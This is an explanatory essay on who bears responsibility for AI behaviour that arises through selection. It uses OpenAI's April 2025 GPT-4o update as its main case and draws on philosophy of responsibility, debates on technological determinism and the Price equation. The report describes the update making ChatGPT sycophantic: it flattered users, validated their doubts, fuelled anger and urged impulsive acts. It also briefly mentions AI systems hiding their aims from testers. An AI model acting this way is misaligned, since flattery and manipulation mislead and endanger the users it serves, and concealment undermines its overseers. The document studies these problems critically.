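# Who is responsible for AI outcomes when selection, not design, shapes the technology

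## Why is it hard to say who is responsible for what AI does?

People disagree about whether responsibility for what AI systems do lies with the people who build them, the companies that sell them, the people who use them, or perhaps nobody. With most products, the answer is easy in principle. An engineer designed the brakes, a manager approved them, and when they fail an investigator looks for the mistake. Responsibility is harder to assign for AI systems because their developers do not specify most of what the systems do. They set up a training process, examine the results and keep the versions that score well. Some traits therefore arise by selection, a process that keeps and copies variants with some traits more than others, whether or not anyone intends it. One example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew within days. The company then published two accounts of what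 had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used OpenAI's ChatGPT each week, most of them with a model named GPT-4o. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of the model. The company said the update was meant to improve its memory, its skills in science and mathematics, and its ability to guide conversations towards useful results (The Decoder, 2025). Users noticed that the new version flattered them, a trait researchers call sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, mentions a user who jokingly asked for an opinion on opening a café that would serve soggy cereal (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with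 sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

To make a chat model, engineers first train a large neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no settled manner of its own. They then train it on examples of good answers written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make highly rated answers more likely. At OpenAI, the signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, the company's written standard for how its models should behave, among other things. The relative weight of the signals shapes how the final model behaves. The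 company tests the model, releases it, and soon replaces it. OpenAI had issued five major updates to GPT-4o within a year, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for May 2026 record the retirement of two older models that few people still used.

The April version of GPT‑4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought the users' ratings had probably made matters worse, since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Nobody at the company had set out to make the model sycophantic, and its Model Spec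 explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

User approval then influenced the technology a second time. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and they tried the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety on a small share of real users. These users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and, as four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily.

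OpenAI also asks experienced staff to spend time with each candidate before launch, in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how much staff had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

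OpenAI went ahead with the update because its metrics were good, even though testers were uneasy. It later called this "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. OpenAI always refers to the decision-makers as "we", and neither it nor the Times names the person who gave the final approval.

The same "we" reversed the decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. That version, GG, dated from late March and was itself one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. OpenAI went back no further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and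 coding that the company did not want to lose.

### Decisions, approval and opacity

People made decisions at every step. They chose the reward signals and set their weights, ran the trial, overruled the testers, and pulled the update. These decisions make it hard to argue that the technology simply turned out that way.

User approval selected for the model's flattery, which its developers did not decide on. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on a pleasant answer is judging that answer. They have no say in the next model's character and probably aren't thinking about it. But if training gives weight to enough of these clicks, the next model will flatter its users.

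Nor could anyone tell beforehand, by inspecting the model, that it would flatter users. People can observe the outputs of a network like this, but its makers cannot fully explain its inner workings, so they have to test for flattery to find out whether it flatters. OpenAI had no such test among its launch checks. But its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, so the model's opacity does little to explain why OpenAI launched without one.

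### What "responsible" can mean

Some of the disagreement about such cases arises because people use "responsibility" in different senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four in 1968. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) use a different set of four and complain that debates about AI often don't specify which sense is meant. This report distinguishes five.

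Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. Causing the explosion does not settle whether anyone may blame them. The users who pressed thumbs-up are each causally responsible for the flattery to a tiny degree, but hardly anyone would say it was their fault. Someone is at fault if they are blameworthy, that is, a fitting target of moral blame.

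Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for what happened, and a person can have it without being to blame. The standard illustration is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Giubilini's *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (2025) compares this with a case from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener in which someone opens a door and breaks a vase behind it. Neither person did anything wrong, but the driver owes the family an explanation and an apology, while the person at the door, in Kiener's view, owes nothing. This is because drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, and nobody has an obligation to guard against vases behind doors. By this standard, OpenAI was accountable for the flattery whether or not it was to blame, because it caused the flattery and its own Model Spec had committed the company to avoiding it. OpenAI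 did answer for it in its two post-mortems, but others wanted more. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) describes a subpoena in which a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy, among much else.

Liability is the legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment, and it too can exist without moral fault. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in a single week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced new suits against the company and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints. These are allegations, and they concern much more than an update that lasted a few days. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) summarises the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning against substituting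 liability for accountability. Accountability applies to everyone who contributed to the outcome, but liability is a search for someone to blame and to compensate the victim, and once someone is found, everyone else may feel excused.

All of these are backward-looking. There is also a forward-looking duty to prevent harm, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn, in which a programmer had to write software to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. He solved the problem as his employers had set it and never considered that somebody might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height while a patient was still lying there, and it crushed the patient. The programmer had overlooked the danger long before anyone was harmed. OpenAI took on forward-looking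 duties after April 2025. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to letting behavioural problems block a release even when the trial numbers look good. A company can accept such duties without admitting past fault, and paying damages does not fulfil them.

### Control and knowledge

Blameworthiness is the hardest of these to establish, because philosophers usually attach two conditions to it. The person must have had an adequate degree of control over what they did, and they must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and what might come of it. (Some lists add freedom from compulsion, which matters once developers plead that their competitors left them no choice.)

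In the GPT-4o case, selection by user approval threatens control. OpenAI set the reward signals but did not choose the trait they produced, and an engineer who worked on one apparently harmless change could not control the combined effect of all the changes. But someone could have withheld the launch, and the reversal four days later shows that the company could undo it. So OpenAI had weak control over what training produced but strong control over what it released. Control over the release seems to count for more, since the flattery could reach the public only that way.

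The model's opacity and the missing test cast doubt on whether the other condition, knowledge, is met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, but most philosophers would not accept that excuse if the ignorance was his own fault, for instance because he had not read a conspicuous caution sign above the button. Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant in this way a "benighting act". Launching without a sycophancy test looks very much like one. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was already researching users' emotional reliance. The testers' unease was also a warning,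 though a vague one.

How much a vague warning sign counts toward blame depends on how specific foresight has to be. Some philosophers hold that a person is to blame for a consequence only if they believed that kind of event might follow. Others think it is enough to have believed that somebody might be harmed. On the stricter view, hearing that the model feels slightly off is far from being warned that it will encourage a fragile user's delusions. So it matters whether staff had identified the problem before the launch. If they had, they knew about the risk but apparently didn't have the final say.

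The philosopher Michael Zimmerman offers a more radical defence. On his argument, even if skipping the test caused the ignorance, skipping it was blameworthy only if somebody knew at the time that it was wrong. If nobody knew, that ignorance must be traced to an earlier lapse, which must meet the same requirement, and so on. Taken strictly, the argument excuses OpenAI and almost everyone else who has done harm through carelessness. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to reject its premise that a wrongdoer must be conscious of the wrong. They hold that a belief at the back of the mind can be enough, and some require only that the wrongdoer could have found out. OpenAI looks blameworthy by those standards. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research there, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not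 only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was speaking of chatbots in general, not the April update, but the looser view requires only general foresight. If that view is right, the case is not a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions.

### Who is "we", and what is "control"?

So far the argument has treated OpenAI as a single agent that either had control or lacked it. The computer scientist Edward Lee, who holds that technology coevolves with the people who use it, thinks the question "are we in control?" contains two others, one of which is who "we" are. If "we" means humanity, it is absurd to think that eight billion people collectively control anything. If it means the engineers of Silicon Valley, or investors, politicians, or the corporations that own the computers, the answer might be yes, but that would reassure nobody. The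 "we" in OpenAI's post-mortems is just as vague. It includes both the testers who had doubts and the managers who went ahead anyway, but leaves out the users whose ratings helped shape the model.

Lee also asks what "control" means. It might be like steering a car through a network of roads, or like steering while the map is still taking shape, so that every turn changes the roads ahead. The rollback of April 2025 fits the first picture, because the company reversed a mistake. What came next fits the second better. OpenAI observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year before. In August it introduced a new default model, GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and customers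 could soon choose a chatbot with a "friendly" personality.

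## Do people steer technology, or does it develop by its own logic?

One could say that OpenAI was steering its product when it changed ChatGPT's manner, or that it was following its market. Historians and philosophers of technology have had the same argument since the 1950s, mostly about factories, power stations and weapons. It matters for responsibility because it is hard to blame people for the course of a technology if they could not have changed it.

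### Autonomous technology

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took the bleak view in *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*, that people go on making choices about technology but choose what efficiency requires. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient one available, in administration and advertising as much as in engineering. Once people can measure which of two methods gets more done, he thought, there is nothing left to decide. A manager has to justify picking the slower method but not the faster one. New methods also create problems that only further methods can solve, as when cars cause traffic jams that call for traffic engineers.

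The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described how people can lose control of technology even though machines have no will of their own, sometimes through drift, as the side effects of many innovations add up to a result nobody intended. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. An organisation that has built a large system starts working to secure the customers, supplies and friendly laws the system needs to keep running. A company that set out to help its users but came to focus on bringing them back every day would fit Winner's description well.

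Critics object that this view treats technology as an agent. In *Shells and peripherals*, Schneider quotes the historian Leo Marx, who wrote in 2010 that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx thought that describing technology as a historical force was harmful because it relieved citizens of decisions they ought to make. He was right about the wording, but Ellul's mechanism consists of people preferring efficient methods, so it doesn't require technology to act. The weakness in Ellul's argument is that he never shows why people could not prefer something else. Amish communities, for example, have refused to own cars for about a century for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

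### The order of invention

The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a more modest determinism in "Do Machines Make History?" (1967). He asked whether technologies arrive in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society. He thought the order was largely fixed, because inventors in different places often invent the same thing at about the same time and rarely get far ahead of what their contemporaries know. For example, no one could build an efficient steam engine until metalworkers could bore an accurate cylinder. On the second question, he argued that a steam mill needs a different workforce from a hand mill, and more supervision.

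Heilbroner then qualified both answers. Societies decide how much and what kind of invention to pay for. He thought determinism held fully only in one period of history, when capitalism had set technical change loose and the public institutions that might direct it were still rudimentary. On this view, people lack control because their institutions are weak, and they could build stronger ones.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a recent version of the argument without the qualification. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. Their evidence resembles Heilbroner's. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886,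 on different continents. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. By their estimate, the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But simultaneous invention does not show that a society that had decided against aluminium would have ended up with it anyway. Whether societies converge on a technology also depends on their circumstances. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations developed, but Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures and nobody there built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that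 people can at least influence which technologies come first, even if many of them come eventually.

### Bicycles and power grids

In the 1980s a group of sociologists turned from technology in general to how people had settled on particular designs. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the bicycle their main example in 1984. The standard bicycle of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel with the rider perched on top. Pinch and Bijker denied that it was a step on a path to the modern bicycle, although it looks like a clumsy one in hindsight. Athletic young men liked the high wheel because it was fast and a little dangerous. Older men, and women in long skirts, saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. Each group had its own idea of a good bicycle, and different designers tried to please different groups.

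John Dunlop's air tyre of 1888 was meant to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and jeered at the tyre until riders using it began to win. They then came to see it as a way to go faster. By the late 1890s, nearly everyone agreed that a bicycle had two low wheels, a chain and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker concluded that people with different aims decide what counts as a working machine, so no machine wins simply because it works better.

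The racetrack complicates their own story, because once rivals were winning on air tyres, a racer who stayed with solid ones lost, whatever he thought of them. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, has a broader complaint about method. He told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that he had started his doctorate at Cornell, a centre of this research, hoping to explain long-run trends in history, and had learned there that determinism was a straw man. He came to think that scholars who study single decisions find choice everywhere, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody chose. Both may be right. As an analogy, he imagines scientists who explain waves by wind or thrown rocks, and who laugh at a colleague who has discovered the tides by noticing that the water rises whenever the Moon is overhead, but can't explain the mechanism.

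The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power, thought that people can shape a technological system more easily while it is young. As companies invest in it, engineers build careers on it and towns grow up around it, the system gains what Hughes called technological momentum and becomes harder to change. American cities that grew up around the car, for example, are hard to convert to walking. This is a problem because people have the most control over a technology early on, when they know least about what it will do.

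Momentum better explains why a system persists than why people built it. Dafoe suspects that scholars exaggerate how often an early choice locks in a bad design, because the winning design was usually cheaper. One of his examples comes from Hughes himself. Britain long relied on small local power stations, which suited its attachment to local government. Despite that system's momentum, Britain replaced it with a cheaper national grid when the local stations became too expensive. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, though Parliament had legislated for the grid in 1926.

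### Competition between societies

In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), Dafoe proposed a mechanism for the long-run trends, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. A society can ignore a new technology at first. But if a rival adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the society can either copy the rival or gradually lose markets, territory or people to it. The technology spreads either way. This is selection among whole societies, based on wealth and military power. An older generation of historians liked to say that technology only opens a door, to which Dafoe replies in the interview that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

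People can therefore choose freely what to build but have less control over whether it spreads. Someone with an idea and a workshop can build an unusual machine, but getting it used everywhere takes money, which they must compete with others to raise. A whole way of life must also survive pressure from neighbouring societies and, over the longest periods, from its natural environment.

Competition can shape decisions without any fighting, because governments and companies drop the options they expect to lose with. Aircraft designers similarly test wings in a wind tunnel to find the bad ones without crashing an aeroplane. A historian reading the minutes of government or company meetings would find only people with ideas and ambitions, and might conclude that competition played no part. This anticipation makes the theory plausible but also hard to test, since almost any decision can be attributed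 to a threat that somebody foresaw.

Dafoe looked for a society that had openly turned away from a military technology, and chose Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gunmaking under central control and let it decline. Dafoe's claim that Japan lost the technology is overstated, because smiths kept making old-fashioned matchlocks. But Japan did stay out of the arms race for about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demanded trade and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years the regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe admits that few cases are this clear, because societies also copy neighbours they merely admire.

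Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders promote new technology partly because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. They found in two centuries of data that states adopted technologies faster when power was spread among several rivals than when a few states dominated.

Competition pushes societies to adopt a technology only under certain conditions. Rivals must be able to reach a society that refuses it, which the sea long made difficult in Japan's case. The technology must also bring a large advantage in wealth or force that nothing else provides. The process takes time, often generations, and even then it determines only the broad outlines of technology. Competition may explain why nearly every state industrialised, but it doesn't explain details such as the shape of the bicycle.

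How well AI meets these conditions depends partly on what leaders believe. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined in the modern era, although governments still respond to warnings about falling behind an adversary. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A president who believes this will act as if the race were real, even if the prize turns out to be smaller than expected.

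The mechanism also leaves a way out. It shows that no society can safely refuse a decisive technology alone, which is different from showing that all of them together could not. Dafoe accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could deploy even imperfectly controlled AI only where doing so was safe. (Whether a single company may plead competition as an excuse is a separate matter.)

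### The sea and the breeder

Edward Lee, the computer scientist who asked who "we" are, applies selection to engineers' own work. He borrows an analogy from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about Breton fishing boats. Every boat is copied from another. A badly made one sinks after a voyage or two and nobody copies it, so one could say that the sea makes the boats. Lee thinks software develops in much the same way. Engineers are "agents of mutation" who produce variants, and their programming languages and tools shape those variants more than their deliberate decisions do. Users and the surrounding culture then determine which products survive. Since the products also change the users, the two coevolve.

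Lee concludes from this that teaching ethics to engineers will not prevent bad outcomes, because a product can do harm even if every decision in its design was ethical. Lee also argues that Facebook's users share the blame for what it became, since they might have had different software if they had been willing to pay for it. Privacy laws disappoint, in Lee's view, because they try to change companies while users go on clicking "accept". Lee says people are "not really" in control but thinks they can nudge the process.

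The sea selects boats by sinking some of them, but it doesn't make decisions. A dog breeder does. She can't design a puppy, and some litters surprise her, but she decides which dogs mate. If she keeps breeding from animals that struggle to breathe, most people would hold her responsible for the next litter. OpenAI's staff were more like the breeder than the sea when they released the version of GPT-4o that users preferred, because they decided which version to release.

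Breeders face market pressure too, as Lee could reply, and one who raises healthy but unfashionable dogs may go out of business. But kennel clubs can rewrite breed standards and governments can ban cruel breeding, which changes what every breeder has to aim at. Lee himself recommends incentives and penalties, and a penalty large enough to determine which products survive is much more than a nudge. His remark that gentle pushes can turn a supertanker also implies that people can steer technology, even if slowly.

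### Technologies that people held back

In several cases, people have held back from using valuable technologies. They would not do so for long if technology simply followed its own logic, though the cases don't all show the same thing.

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with rules. These required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 companies could sell insulin made by engineered bacteria. The biologists had delayed the technology a little and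 made it safer, but had not given it up. It helped that the field was small, much of it was publicly funded, and there was hardly an industry yet.

Human reproductive cloning is a stricter case. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has proven that they cloned a person, and many countries forbid it. Barnett and colleagues concede that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but answer that a clone takes decades to grow up, so a country that allowed cloning would not benefit soon. This is a fair point, though it leaves out how many people find the idea repugnant.

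AI Impacts, a research group, has been collecting such cases through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated so far, along with a longer list of merely plausible ones, such as airships and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

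AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. Geoengineering, here cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits a thousand times larger, but climate scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made it about ten times more expensive to build. In challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first covid trial of this kind only after regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

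Restraint lasted in these cases partly because it reinforced itself. Utilities that build few reactors do not learn to build them cheaply, so they have little temptation to return to nuclear power. Opponents of geoengineering argue that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they block the experiments that could show whether it is. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse approval, since the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. Strong norms supported the rules, and a drug company that violated these norms by infecting volunteers would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. But norms can weaken quickly. After one prominent scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

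This fits Dafoe's conditions rather well. Cooling the planet would benefit everybody, so a country that paid for it would gain no lead over its rivals. AI Impacts gives this as the main reason to doubt its own cases, because it is unclear who could have captured the value. Barnett and colleagues add that countries can easily forgo nuclear power when coal and gas do the same job. They would rather study technologies without a substitute, such as nuclear weapons, or strong encryption, which the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s.

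Nuclear weapons are a poor example of technological inevitability. Only nine states have them. Many others could have built them but did not, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. Treaties and powerful allies allowed these states to do without them. The theory that a decisive advantage makes adoption inevitable also risks being circular. If people's decision to give up a technology is taken as proof that it offered no decisive advantage, no case of restraint could count against the theory, so the advantage has to be estimated beforehand.

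For AI, most estimates of the advantage are high, and AI Impacts saw further reasons for pessimism. Taboos worked on geoengineering while the field was young, but thousands of people have already built careers in AI. A data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine, whereas an inspector can recognise a nuclear plant under construction. A single AI system might endanger everyone, so even occasional failures of restraint would be too many, while the danger from nuclear plants perhaps grows only in proportion to their number. Companies also expect to keep much of the value of AI for themselves. AI would be more comparable to nuclear power if the most capable systems turn out to need large facilities that outsiders can track.

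### Brakes and steering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such comparisons overlook what already slows technology down. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects technological determinism and describes AI as a tool that people can and should control. Inventing a method, building a product on it and getting people to use it are separate steps, and the last is slow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Electricity took nearly forty years to raise productivity, because owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, which would give institutions time to shape it.

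They have since put more weight on how fast AI is improving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep growing quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. They call many AI chief executives determinists, and find the same outlook among some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe.

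However, a technology can change slowly without anyone steering it. Whatever slows the adoption of new products also does much less to slow changes to products people already use. GPT-4o, for example, became more flattering without anyone having to adopt anything. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't imply continuity with earlier technologies. It also rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

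Zimmerman (2026), writing in the magazine Palladium, defends human control on other grounds. He agrees with the determinists that inventions build on earlier inventions and that a choice at one branch can redirect a whole civilisation. But he argues that evolution also depends on chance, and that people can always answer a bad technology by building another. He is surely right that they can build it, but Dafoe asks whether they can keep using it once their rivals have something more profitable.

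Dafoe thinks people can steer technology, though less than reformers hope. His favourite example is the seat belt, which someone could have invented before the car. To steer this way deliberately, a person has to find two workable paths that others have not already taken and foresee where each leads. AI safety research is one of the better candidates, but companies would have done much of it anyway because unreliable assistants sell badly. He guesses that without researchers who cared about safety for its own sake, the main techniques for making chatbots behave might have arrived two years later. He would therefore focus extra effort on problems that the market will not solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their aims from the people testing them.

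## How can selection give AI traits that nobody chose?

Biologists have defined selection quite precisely, though the earlier examples of Breton fishing boats and the end of Japan's isolation may make it sound like a loose metaphor. Their definition doesn't require genes or living things, so anyone can check whether AI meets it and, in simple cases, work out what follows.

### Variation, success and heredity

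In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another. Some kinds must survive and reproduce at a higher rate than others in their environment. Offspring must resemble their parents, so that the descendants of successful members tend to be successful too. While all three conditions hold, the population will change. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea, although he also offers two new versions.

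Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he counted culture as one. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria live in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will make up a growing share of the total, although both are multiplying. An AI product's share of users can likewise fall while its number of users rises. Selection can act even on bare molecules. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA in a test tube. When they added a substance that hinders copying, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the substance both took one minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the substance was present.

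### What varies and what people copy

System prompts are the easiest part of AI to copy. Companies try different wordings, drop the ones that do badly on whatever measure they watch, and reuse the others with small edits, so later prompts inherit most of their text from earlier ones.

Developers also copy whole models and fine-tune them, training them a little further for a narrower purpose. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) arranged 1.86 million models on the sharing website Hugging Face into family trees. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, as heredity requires. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child, because developers tend to make the same changes. For example, they drop languages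 other than English and replace restrictive licences with permissive ones, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' published descriptions, not their behaviour, so their study provides little evidence about how a trait like flattery passes down.

Finished products compete for users. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that favoured companies could withdraw scores they disliked. (Several of the authors work for Cohere, a competitor.) OpenAI did something similar when it released the GPT-4o candidate that trial users preferred. Picking the best of 27 variants involves variation and unequal success, but it involves heredity only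 if the next model builds on the winner. That was uncertain on Chatbot Arena, because nothing guaranteed that the variant with the published score was the one the public could use.

Companies vary too. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in the 1980s that profit selects among companies' routines much as nature selects among genes. A successful company passes its routines on to new departments, to imitators and to start-ups founded by its former staff. Heredity is probably weakest here, because a rival sees only part of what made a company successful and may well copy the wrong part.

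Selection at one of these levels can work against selection at another. Lewontin mentions a mould in which a defective component of the cell makes more copies of itself than the normal one, but kills the mould if it takes over completely. A flattering chatbot might likewise win every trial inside a company and still drive away its customers.

Ordinary training is less clearly a form of selection, because developers adjust a single network many times and have no population of networks to choose from. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore classes training as development, like the growth of an animal, and reserves evolution for whole trained models that people copy, modify, deploy or abandon. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "selection pressures" for both the effects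 of training and the choices of those who deploy and use AI agents. The experiments below often use the same evolutionary terms but do quite different things, so the distinction matters when reading them.

### The Price equation

In the 1970s George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory in London, found a way to separate selection from everything else that changes a population. His equation is:

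Change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a variant's score on some trait, and w is its fitness, meaning how much it contributes to the next round compared with the average variant, so fitness averages 1. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is the average, across variants, of each one's distance from the average trait score multiplied by its distance from average fitness, and it is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Δz is the difference in trait score between a variant and its copies, and E stands for the average. The first term measures selection, and the second measures what biologists call transmission, the change that occurs because copies differ systematically from their originals.

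Suppose that three AI assistants are equally common and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for flattery on a scale from 0 to 1, so the mean is 0.50. Their monthly retention rates, which measure fitness here, are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. For every 100 users this month, the three will have 90, 100 and 110 next month (a rate above 1 means that users bring their friends). Nobody alters the assistants, so Δz is zero and so is the second term. The least flattering assistant is 0.3 below the mean for flattery and 0.1 below the mean for fitness, and these multiply to 0.03. The most flattering is above both means by the same amounts, so its product is also 0.03, and the middle one's is zero. The three products average 0.02, so the average flattery score across users rises to 0.52.

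A change that small is easy to miss, but it compounds. After ten rounds the least flattering assistant has 9% of the users, the middle one 25% and the most flattering 66%, and the mean is about 0.67. Each round's calculation divides the retention rates by their new average, because fitness is relative. Nobody in the example selects for flattery. The users are deciding whether to come back, and the company may never have measured flattery.

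With only these three assistants, the mean can never pass 0.8, and it rises more slowly as the other two disappear. It would rise further if developers kept making altered copies of the leader and some of them scored 0.9.

The developers could counteract this through the second term, transmission. If they retrain every assistant each month so that its successor scores 0.02 lower, transmission contributes −0.02 in the first round and exactly cancels selection. If they stop, scores start rising again. So a trait that nobody chose may persist simply because nobody corrects it.

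Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation predicts nothing by itself. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it is true of any population. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner answers that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. The equation defines selection, but someone still has to find out whether flattering assistants keep more users.

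### Do people come back for flattery?

Most of the evidence suggests that people prefer sycophantic AI, at least to some extent. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled assistants. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher for quality and trusted the model more.

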